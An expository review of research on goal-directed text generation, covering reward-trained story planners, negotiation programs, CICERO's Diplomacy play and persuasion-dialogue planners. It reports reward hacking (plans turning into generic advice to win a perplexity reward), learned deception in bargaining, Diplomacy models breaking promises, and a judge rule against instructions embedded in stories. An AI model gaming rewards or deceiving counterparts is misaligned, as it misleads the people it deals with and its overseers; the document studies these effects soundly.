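
They used 30 novels published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had already read them. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books and kept four books for the final test. For each chapter, the model received:

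- a sketch of the whole book's plot;
- a summary of the story so far;
- descriptions of the three main characters;
- the previous chapter;
- a short synopsis of the next chapter, on average 7.4% of the chapter's length.

The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, reasoned about this material and wrote a more detailed plan. A second copy, which stayed fixed during training, then measured how much the plan helped it predict the real chapter.

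The measure was perplexity, which is how surprised a language model is by a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave each actual token a probability of about 1 in 20, using a geometric average. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan reduces it:

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan)

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
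| From 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| From 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

Suppose a chapter has a perplexity of 20 without the plan and 19.7 with it. The improvement is 1.5%, so the reward is 0.9. The change per token is small, but over a chapter of 2,500 tokens it makes the exact text more than ten million billion times as probable. Before training, the model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. The low first threshold let the model learn from small improvements.

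For each chapter in training, the model wrote 16 plans. Training then made it more likely to write plans like those that scored above the group's average. The copy of the model that wrote the final chapters did not receive this training, so any improvement had to come from the plans.

Gurung and Lapata asked people who worked in creative writing to compare the resulting chapters. Each comparison covered 20 pairs. The table gives the trained planner's wins and losses, with its share of the decided cases in brackets.

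| Judged on | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 13–4 (76.5%) | 11–6 (64.7%) |
| Plot | 9–8 (52.9%) | 10–6 (62.5%) |
| Characters | 7–8 (46.7%) | 8–5 (61.5%) |
| Creativity | 13–3 (81.2%) | 12–5 (70.6%) |
| Development | 9–8 (52.9%) | 10–5 (66.7%) |
| Language | 12–3 (80.0%) | 10–7 (58.8%) |

Readers preferred chapters written from the trained plans to chapters written without a plan. The clearest gains were in creativity and language, and there was almost no difference in plot, where one would expect a plan to help most. Chapters from trained plans also beat chapters from untrained plans overall, 11 wins to 6, but that difference could easily be chance. When three people judged the same pairs in a preliminary test, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and only 0.06 on language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

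The assumption behind the reward had some support across 60 comparisons, in which plans that improved prediction more tended to win, with a correlation of 0.33. But readers always preferred the real chapters to the generated ones. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the trained planner beat writing without a plan by only 9 to 8.

Training the model directly on the chapters worked much worse. It fell into repetition, and the trained planner beat it 18 to 2.

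### When plans turn into generic advice

A reward for useful plans can favour bad ones. Gurung and Lapata published two plans for a chapter of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell to pass one girl's constant vomiting to their doctor. The untrained model's plan describes the scenes in order and improves prediction by 1.50%. The trained model's plan mentions the spell, jumps ahead to a reunion between a mother and daughter, and keeps repeating that the chapter "ends with a sense of closure". It improves prediction by 2.58%, enough for the maximum reward.

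Training also made the model copy more from its input. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear in the input fell from 60.7% to 29.8%. Repeating the right names and facts may well help a model predict a chapter, but it adds little to the plan.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, December 2025) reported that this was a wider problem. Under the original reward, the model drifted towards generic writing advice, such as saying that the chapter should be interesting, instead of specific events.

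This is probably because most tokens in a chapter depend more on its prose style than on its plot. Suppose a 2,500-token chapter contains one 20-token sentence about the stopped clock. A plan that mentions the clock might double the probability of each token in that sentence, but this would reduce the chapter's perplexity by only 0.55%, for a reward of 0.5. Generic advice that made every token 3% more likely would reduce it by 2.9% and earn the full reward. A reward intended for planning can therefore mostly reward style. This would also fit the human results, in which language improved more than plot.

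Gurung and colleagues changed the reward to discourage advice that would suit any chapter:

reward = improvement on the real chapter − 0.5 × improvement on a random chapter from another book

Under the new reward, generic advice that improved both chapters by 2.9% would score 1.45, while a specific plan that improved the real chapter by 2% and did nothing for the other would score 2. But the plan that only added the clock would still score 0.55, so a small clue can still score lower than good general advice.

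The plans became more varied. The ratio of different words to total words in a plan rose from 0.046 to 0.136. Under the original reward, the plan for one chapter of *The God of the Woods* described it as "an important chapter in the story". Under the new reward, the plan has an officer tell a suspect, Louise, that somebody has accused her of involvement in a disappearance. She answers sarcastically while worrying about her younger brother. The synopsis already included the accusation, but the plan added how Louise would react and why. Gurung and colleagues did not ask readers to compare chapters written under the two rewards, so it is unclear how much the more specific plans improved the writing.

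Even a reward with a definite right answer can be hard to interpret. The same study trained a model to decide whether a short story contained a plot hole that a language model had inserted, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 89%. With the study's method for shortening the reasoning and a penalty for length, accuracy reached 94% while the model used an average of six tokens, which leaves room for little besides the answer. The model may have found the contradictions without writing out its reasoning, or it may have learned to recognise signs that a language model had altered the text. In the second case, a story generator trained with this detector as its reward could learn to hide those signs and still write plot holes.

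### Rewarding chapters with model judges

Wan and Chen used model judges to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to work with NSTAgent, their system for recording characters, events and unfulfilled promises. The training stories had target lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 words, but they trained the model on one chapter at a time, and only on the first ten.

Its reward was

R = L × [½ × (C + Q)/2 + ½ × S]

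where L is 1 if the chapter is within 20% of its target length and 0 otherwise. The other letters are scores from 0 to 1 for consistency with earlier chapters (C), writing quality (Q) and the accuracy of the updated record (S). A chapter of the right length with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 would earn 0.8. The same chapter at 25% over its target length would earn nothing.

Half of the reward therefore depends on keeping the record correctly. The judge checks that new promises are specific, that the model has not invented past events, and that it marks a promise as fulfilled only when the story supports this. The judges are also instructed to treat the story as data, in case it contains text that reads like an instruction to them.

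Wan and Chen tested the model at several points in training by having it write 10,000-word stories from 20 prompts. A model judge counted contradictions and scored quality from 1 to 10.

| Training steps | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

By the last test, contradictions had fallen by about a fifth. The model still made about twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was used in the same system without reward training.

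The improvement is promising but uncertain. Wan and Chen ran the training only once, and scores got worse before they got better. The training and testing judges were both DeepSeek models, so the story generator could have learned to write what that family of models scores highly. No human readers checked the stories.

### How much of an author's aim a reward can capture

Suppose an author wants readers to be able to work out from the stopped clock that the nephew is lying. A reward based on verbs could score the gardener story as highly as the nephew story.

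Gurung and Lapata's reward gets closer to the author's aim because the real chapter reflects the author's choices. If the author mentions the clock in chapter two, a plan that includes it should score better, even if the clock doesn't matter until chapter twenty. But the reward would be just as high for including a useless clock that appeared in a published gardener story, and it could penalise a better clue than the one the author used. The model also already has a sketch of the whole plot, so it learns to fill in the details of somebody else's story, like a system that writes from an outline. It gets little practice at choosing an ending and working out how to prepare for it.

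Wan and Chen's reward doesn't require the model to imitate an existing chapter, so the model could invent its own clue. It can also earn credit for recording that the clock needs an explanation, and for fulfilling that promise if it later writes the chapter that explains it. But each training attempt covers only one chapter, so the reward for planting the clock in chapter two can't depend on whether chapter twenty uses it. A model could also avoid the problem by making few promises, and the gardener story might score well if the model never recorded the clock as something to explain.

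To reward the model for a clock in chapter two that later helps expose the nephew, training would have to run to the end of the story and assign some of the credit to that chapter. Each score would then require a whole story, and a reader or a model judge would still have to decide whether the clue made the solution fair.

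## Tying messages to intended actions in negotiation and Diplomacy

A negotiated deal can be scored, so nobody has to judge whether the negotiator's words achieved their aim. For example, a buyer who talks the price down from $245 to $225 has saved $20. Researchers can therefore train a text generator on the deals it reaches and test it in negotiations with people who have different goals.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

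In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a program to bargain in ordinary English without a hand-written strategy. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. For each player, the items have private point values that add up to 10. If the players fail to agree, both score zero.

The program first learned by imitation from 5,808 conversations between people. Given one player's values, it learned to predict the words of both players. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two ways of making it pursue points:

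- **Self-play.** The program practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. Training made its words more likely if the conversation ended with an above-average score, and less likely if it ended with a below-average one.
- **Rollouts.** Before each reply, the program wrote ten candidates. It simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, playing both sides, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

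In one conversation, the program used both methods and the items had these values:

| Items | Value of each to the program | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 | 1 |
| 2 hats | 5 | 2 |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 |

The program began by offering the ball in return for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused. The program then asked for only the hats, and the person accepted, for a final score of 10 to 6. If they had taken one hat each and the person had kept everything else, the score would have been 5 to 8. The program's concession looked generous, but the program lost no points by making it, because the books were worthless to it.

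Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and call them learned deception, in which the program pretends to want an item so that it can give the item up later. If so, the first offer prepared for the second, which is one sign of goal-directedness. But a program that always opened by asking for nearly everything would have made the same offer. A better test would be whether the program demands worthless items more often than the imitation model does. The second offer is clearer evidence of a different sign, because the program still got both hats after being refused.

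The next table gives average scores against people. The first two columns of scores count failed negotiations as zero.

| System | Program | Person | Deals reached | Program's score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Self-play and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

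The combined system outscored its human partners, but its overall score was no better than that of plain imitation because so many people walked away from the negotiation. Self-play training improved scores only when failed negotiations were excluded. Rollouts alone raised the overall score.

The combined system scored 8.3 to the imitation model's 4.2 when the two negotiated, and they reached a deal 94.4% of the time. It had learned to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on its practice partner, but people often preferred to take nothing rather than agree.

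### Separating what to say from how to say it

Self-play also affected the program's English. In simplified form, the credit that each of its words received was

credit = 0.95^(tokens left in the conversation) × (final score − average score)

If the program scored 8 when its average was 5, its last word received a credit of 3, and a word 20 tokens earlier received about 1.1. The credit was the same whether the word was part of a shrewd offer or a grammatical error, so a lucky deal could reinforce ungrammatical English.

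When Lewis and colleagues let both practice partners learn, the language drifted away from human English, so they kept one fixed. They also added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reward training. Even so, the program's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although some of this could reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse English. The program also learned to write "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, messages that began with "I agree" usually came just before a deal.

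In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) sorted messages into 50 groups for each set of items, according to what tended to happen next in the conversation and what deal followed. "I need the hat" and "could I have the hat?" could therefore fall into the same group. One part of the program chose a group, and another turned that choice into a sentence. Reward training changed only the first part, so it could not damage the second.

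With this restriction, the program repeated a message in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% when reward training could change any part of the program. Its advantage over a word-by-word program was smaller in conversations with people. After reward training, it scored 6.26 and the word-by-word program scored 6.01. People rated its language 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for the word-by-word program. With rollouts instead of reward training, it scored 7.45, compared with 6.99.

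The 50 groups had no names, so a developer could not simply tell the program to make a particular offer. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used readable dialogue acts instead. A dialogue act is the kind of move an utterance makes, such as asking a question or proposing a price. Their system bargained over real items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist in three steps:

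1. A parser turned the other person's message into a dialogue act. "How about 150?" became propose(150).
2. A manager chose the next act, such as counter(245), from the acts so far.
3. A generator found a human sentence that had performed the same act in a similar context, and filled in the new price.

They also trained a word-by-word system for comparison. In the table, a utility of 1 means the program got its own target price, and 0 means the two sides met halfway. People rated how much their partner behaved like a reasonable human on a scale of 1 to 5.

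| System | Human-likeness | Utility | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Words, trained for utility | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Acts, trained for utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |
| Acts, with hand-written pricing rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |

Reward training on words made the language degenerate into repetition. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the utility-trained system's output. He and colleagues also trained one version to reach fair deals and another to have long conversations, and in each, three sentences made up all of the output. One buyer kept telling the seller, "it's in good condition condition." Training on dialogue acts avoided this because the sentences came from people.

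It did not produce a good negotiator, though. The act-based system learned to state a demand and refuse to change it, and 78% of its negotiations failed. If we score each failed negotiation with people as −1, as in training, the average reward fell from about −0.11 for imitation to −0.56 after reward training. As in the hat game, stubbornness worked on the practice partner but not on people. A hand-written rule to split the difference did better, at about −0.08.

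Both act-based and word-based systems changed their behaviour when the reward changed. For example, the act-based buyer asked more questions when rewarded for long conversations. Such a change in behaviour is one of the four signs, but the developers had to retrain the system for each new goal. Later systems similarly choose among persuasion strategies, including on this price-bargaining task.

### How CICERO plans its moves and messages

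Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then they all reveal their moves at once. An attack often needs another player's support, but no promise is binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe CICERO, a program from Meta that combined a planning engine with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The planner decided what to do, and the language model wrote messages to help bring it about. In each turn, CICERO worked as follows:

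1. **Predict the other players.** A model trained on human games estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusted these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player.
2. **Choose a move.** CICERO picked the move with the best expected result against those predictions, with a slight preference for moves consistent with its own messages.
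3. **Set an intent for each message.** The intent paired CICERO's planned move with a move for the recipient. CICERO considered only moves that the recipient was likely to make or would benefit from, and chose the one that helped CICERO most.
4. **Write candidate messages.** The language model received the intent along with the board and the conversation.
5. **Filter the messages.** Separate checks removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the intent, and messages likely to make CICERO's planned move less successful.
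6. **Plan again.** CICERO repeated the process whenever it sent or received a message, and finally played its latest plan.

The first step matters because players lie. CICERO did not try to classify messages as true or false. For given expectations about everyone else, its prediction for a player had the form

P(move) ∝ P(move in human games, given the conversation) × exp(value of the move / λ)

Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and people who make such promises withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20%. Attacking would be worth one point more to England, which makes its promise weaker evidence that it will withdraw. With λ at 10, the predicted chance of an attack is about 22%, close to the human rate. It rises to 40% with λ at 1 and 65% with λ at 0.5.

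To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers had another model label each human message with the moves it implied. They then trained the language model to write the message from the label. In one example, CICERO, playing England, plans to move an army into Norway and asks Russia whether this would be a problem. With a different plan, it asks Russia for help taking Denmark next year.

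Experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 situations and found 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent. This is direct evidence that changing the goal changes the text. The difference may look small because a vague or friendly message is consistent with almost any plan.

On small test sets, one set of CICERO's filters caught 83% of nonsense messages, and another caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent. For the last filter, CICERO predicted how everyone would play after each candidate message, which could stop it from telling an enemy where it was about to attack. Experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

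CICERO also adapted its plans to other players' replies. In one position, playing France at war with England, it proposed a truce. When England accepted, CICERO planned to pull back its fleet and move its armies away from the coast. When England refused, it planned an attack. When England demanded that it first abandon two territories, it withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place. These adjustments were made within a turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, so it could not, for example, flatter Austria in order to betray it three years later.

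CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

### Whether CICERO won by talking

These results do not show how much the messages contributed, since a silent player with excellent tactics might also have won. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the messages' contribution in two ways.

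First, CICERO filled all seven seats in 180 games, with only three of the copies able to send messages. Those three sent normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in others. Sending only messages about moves worked best, but it gained just 0.2 supply centres over random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

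This is strong evidence that CICERO did not need to talk to beat other copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people. Copies of the same planner may predict one another well without talking, whereas a person's plans are harder to guess and perhaps easier to change.

The second test used 24 games with two to four people in each and CICERO in the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

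To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before negotiating. An attempt counted as a success if the recipient's final moves included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of attempts on other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. An automatic parser identified the suggestions, and about a fifth of the successes it detected were errors.

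Distrust may explain part of the gap. The players knew that some opponents were programs and became good at spotting them. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet the parser flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people, although about half of the flags were false alarms.

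The two studies are compatible. CICERO's messages followed from its plans, so they were goal-directed in a way that imitation alone would not produce. But most of its wins seem to have come from the planner's tactics, and its messages were less effective than a person's at influencing what other players did.

### General-purpose models without a planner

Large language models can now negotiate from written instructions alone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over a rental agreement, a job offer and the price of a chair.

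Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value when they reached a deal. The agent that claimed the most value overall tricked its opponents into revealing their positions, but it ranked in the bottom 4% in opponents' ratings of the experience.

The best all-round agent was told to prepare before it spoke, so it worked out its priorities, limits, what the other side might want and which strategy to use. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for total value created. Since its opponents used the same model, this is good evidence that the prompt helped it reach its goals. But the prompt also contained safeguards against revealing the agent's strategy, and nobody tested the preparation separately.

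Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked more closely at how models use information about the other party. Two agents, both using the reasoning model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's preferences. An agent scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal deal.

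| Who had the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. In their written reasoning, the models usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but the seller then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not.

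The researchers also randomly varied how important price was to each agent. This had little effect on the final price, which mostly followed the first price mentioned. These agents did poorly on the test of changing the goal, but here the test changed only how strongly sellers preferred a higher price and buyers a lower one.

When agents had to write a plan before each offer, stating what they would give and what they would ask for in return, informed agents reached no better deals. Negotiations failed in 20% of cases instead of 13%, though that difference could be due to chance. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that a plan for one exchange is not enough without a strategy that connects it to later ones. The winning prompt in the MIT competition asked for a strategy for the whole negotiation, which may be why planning appeared more useful there.

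General-purpose models can also play full games of Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave them a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary, but no planning engine. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and the weakest model 29.4.

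Exchanging messages did not clearly help o3, the best player. It won by 3.1 points without messages but beat the second-placed model, Kimi-K2, by only 0.65 points with them, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies made it less likely to take their territory.

This set-up did not force a model's moves to match its messages. A separate analysis, which used a language model as judge, found that four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic, because the models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, which are easy to keep, and broke promises to support another player's units. But they also report that models often got support orders wrong, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. Telling the difference would require checking whether the model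 was already planning another move when it made the promise, as researchers could with CICERO.

Several 2026 studies return to reward training, now with much stronger language models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the model itself to bargain, arguing that an external bidding component takes the strategic decisions away from it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) still partly separates offers from wording. The model sends structured offers alongside free text, so a program can score the offers without interpreting the text.

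*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses reward training to correct a weakness in how leading models sell to several buyers at once. The models focused too much on the bids they already had instead of finding out what others would pay. A higher bid may come only after a question that earns nothing by itself, so a seller has to give up an immediate gain to seek a larger one.

Some of these weaknesses may also shrink as models improve. In supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the available value and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. Qwen3-235B and o3 both date from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how well the strongest current models bargain.

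## Choosing the next move in persuasion, support and sales conversations

A program can score the deal that ends a negotiation, but in persuasion, emotional support and sales the goal is a change in the other person, such as deciding to give to charity, feeling less distressed or agreeing to a new price. Researchers have to work out how the program should choose its next move and how to tell whether the person has really changed.

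### The conversation as a decision process

Most of the systems in this area treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning for a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- The state is the conversation so far.
- The action is the program's next dialogue act, such as telling a story or proposing a donation.
- The transition is the step to the next state, in which the program puts the act into words and the other person replies.
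- The reward depends on success, often with a deduction for delay.

For a successful conversation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, use

reward = 1 − 0.001 × number of turns

Success after four turns earns 0.996 and success after eight earns 0.992, so speed matters only in choosing between conversations that both succeed.

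*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) classifies dialogue acts as irreversible, whereas a program can discard steps in a reasoning problem. A program that asks someone for money too early can't take the question back and try a story instead. To compare asking with telling a story, it has to simulate the person's reaction or learn from earlier conversations.

### Tree search on a charity appeal

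*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces GDP-Zero, a system that simulates the person it is trying to persuade to donate to the charity Save the Children. Human persuaders would be difficult to imitate because they differ so much in what they do next. Programs that Yu and colleagues trained to predict a persuader's next dialogue act were right at most 25% of the time.

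GDP-Zero needs no training. It has ChatGPT play both sides of imagined conversations and suggest which acts to try. Suppose the donor has just said, "I've heard of them, but I don't know where the money goes." The program repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a dialogue act to explore, favouring acts that have gone well and acts that it has rarely tried.
2. It writes a message that performs the act and simulates the donor's reply. It may continue with further acts.
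3. It estimates the value of the resulting conversation by adding a direct request for a donation and simulating ten answers. A refusal scores −1, a neutral answer 0, a positive one 0.5 and a donation 1. If three answers are donations, four are positive, two are neutral and one is a refusal, the value is 0.4.
4. It updates the average value of every act that led there.

In the form that Yu and colleagues print, the rule for the first step is to pick the act with the highest total of

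average value + √(simulations so far) / (1 + simulations of this act)

After nine simulations, the totals might be:

| Act | Simulations | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a story about a child | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Propose a donation | 3 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Explain how the charity works | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The program would explore the explanation next, because one simulation is too few to judge it by. When the simulations run out, it chooses the act it has explored most often, since the search keeps returning to acts that go well.

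One strange reply from the simulated donor could skew the whole search, so GDP-Zero organises its tree by sequences of acts instead of exact words, and simulates up to three versions of each exchange. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this contributed more than any other part of the design.

When GDP-Zero ran 50 simulations per reply, a ChatGPT judge found it more persuasive than plain ChatGPT in 59.32% of comparisons, but each reply took over 12 minutes. With ten simulations, each reply took about 35 seconds, and the judge preferred GDP-Zero in 51% to 58% of comparisons, depending on a setting that controls exploration.

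Yu and colleagues used ten simulations when they tested the system with people. Afterwards, the 40 people who had talked to GDP-Zero put their probability of donating at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.73 for the 35 who had talked to plain ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, differed more clearly. People gave GDP-Zero 4.30 and ChatGPT 3.77 for increasing their intention to donate, and they found GDP-Zero less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96).

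These gains probably did not come from looking far ahead. The program had seven acts to choose from, so ten simulations were barely enough to try each once. GDP-Zero also sends the best-rated message it simulated for the chosen act, which improved its scores with the ChatGPT judge.

### Learned planners and nested rollouts

A search that takes half a minute per reply is too slow for most conversations. The PPDPP system instead uses a small model to choose the dialogue act and a frozen language model, one that training leaves unchanged, to put it into words. According to *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), the small model first imitates labelled human conversations, then practises with a simulated partner while another language model supplies the reward.

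If a planner's training rewards cover whole conversations, it can learn to prefer an act that usually helps several turns later, without searching during the conversation. Picking an act without looking ahead therefore doesn't necessarily make a planner short-sighted, though Rakib and colleagues criticise PPDPP on those grounds.

DialogXpert has a frozen language model suggest four dialogue acts. A small network then estimates the value of each, and the system uses the one with the highest estimate. DialogXpert also tracks the other person's apparent emotions so that the network can take them into account.

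Wang and colleagues' system, NRPA-GD, returns to searching but simulates whole conversations. It gives each dialogue act a weight and picks acts at random, with higher weights making an act more likely. After several simulated conversations, it raises the weights of the acts in the best one:

- each act in the best conversation gains α × (1 − its current probability);
- every other act loses α × its current probability.

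α sets the size of the change. If three acts are equally likely and α is 1, one update raises the chosen act's probability from 33% to about 58%. The system then simulates more conversations with the new weights. In a two-level search, each trial is itself a complete one-level search. On the charity task, one level took about four minutes and two levels took 17.

Each weight applies to an act throughout the conversation. The weights can make questions more common, for example, but they can't represent a rule such as "ask a question, then propose a donation". Any such order has to come from the sequence that the search finds.

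*UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added simulated people with different personalities and ways of resisting, such as doubting the charity or stalling for time. The table gives success rates and average numbers of turns from the paper's comparison, which used the two-level version of both nested systems.

| System | Charity appeal | Emotional support | Price bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
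| Plain prompting | 46.8%, 8.3 turns | 76.9%, 5.1 turns | 38.3%, 6.5 turns |
| GDP-Zero | 32.8%, 9.1 turns | not given | not given |
| PPDPP | 46.3%, 8.2 turns | 84.6%, 4.6 turns | 61.2%, 5.6 turns |
| DialogXpert | 91.3%, 3.3 turns | 98.8%, 2.3 turns | 97.5%, 2.3 turns |
| NRPA-GD | not given | 100%, 4.2 turns | 100%, 2.7 turns |
| UP-NRPA | 98.5%, 3.1 turns | 100%, 2.8 turns | 100%, 2.9 turns |

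These systems used different language models, so the table exaggerates the effect of planning. DialogXpert, which used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, succeeded in 94.0% of support conversations and 87.5% of bargaining conversations even without the reward training that teaches it to choose between acts. Reward training raised those rates by about five and ten percentage points, respectively.

### Why near-perfect scores are weak evidence about people

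In these tests, a language model plays the donor, patient or seller, and model judges usually decide whether the conversation succeeded. NRPA-GD has a further advantage because its rehearsals use the same kind of simulated partner as the test. A real person might react quite differently.

Wang and colleagues' tutoring experiment suggests that a simulated partner can make the task easy. The program had to help a simulated student correct a translation. This took 2.04 turns on average with GPT-4o-mini and a one-level search, but only 1.22 with Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model. In the main experiments, the same model played both tutor and student. If it did here too, the smaller model probably finished sooner because its simulated student was easier to teach, not because it was a better tutor.

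Simulated donors can agree just as readily. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) includes a conversation in which the persuader only praises the donor for caring, and the donor calls this "a fantastic opportunity" and offers to contribute. When the persuader asks how much the donor would like to give, the model playing the donor slips into the persuader's role and replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" By contrast, some people in the human conversations that the researchers used agreed to donate and then gave nothing, so the researchers' reward includes a penalty for changes of mind.

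A less compliant simulator produces very different scores. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, built one that tracks the simulated person's beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Beliefs, desires and intentions can change only in response to an attempt to influence the person, and fixed rules limit each change. Against this simulator, GPT-5.5 obtained a promise to donate in 45% of conversations without a planner, 45% with DialogXpert and 44% with PPDPP.

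DialogXpert's success rate was therefore about half what it was in the earlier table, and its advantage over plain prompting had disappeared. The newer language model may explain part of this, since GPT-5.5 may already choose good acts without help. The new simulator may not be accurate either, as Ma and colleagues checked its realism with a model judge and acknowledge that it still needs calibrating against human data. But if changing the simulator can halve a success rate, a 98% score with one simulator is a poor prediction of how people will respond.

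### Persuading residents to leave a fire

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems with both simulated and real people. In their scenario, a wildfire is approaching a town and an operator has to persuade a resident to leave. The residents include Bob, who wants to finish his work, and Ross, who is stranded in a van with elderly passengers.

DiPS chooses among several persuasion strategies, each drawn from earlier conversations with a particular resident. At every turn, a trained network uses the resident's recent messages to estimate which strategy is most likely to lead to evacuation. A language model then writes the reply from examples of that strategy. Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with plain prompting and with a system that retrieves examples from all the conversations.

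| Residents | Plain prompting | Examples from all conversations | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22 of 27 (81%) | 21 of 27 (78%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| People playing the roles | 42 of 54 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |

DiPS came last with simulated residents but first with people, so the simulation gave the wrong ranking. However, DiPS's lead over plain prompting with people was only two conversations. The test with people still differed from a real emergency, because participants were deciding whether a character would leave and were in no danger themselves.

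When people played Ross, the automated operators persuaded him in only 9 of 18 conversations, whereas human operators in an earlier experiment had succeeded in 27 of 29. Ross needed somebody to send a vehicle, and the language models often wrote reassuring messages without committing to a workable plan. The comparison is imperfect because experimenters had played Ross in the earlier study, using recorded lines.

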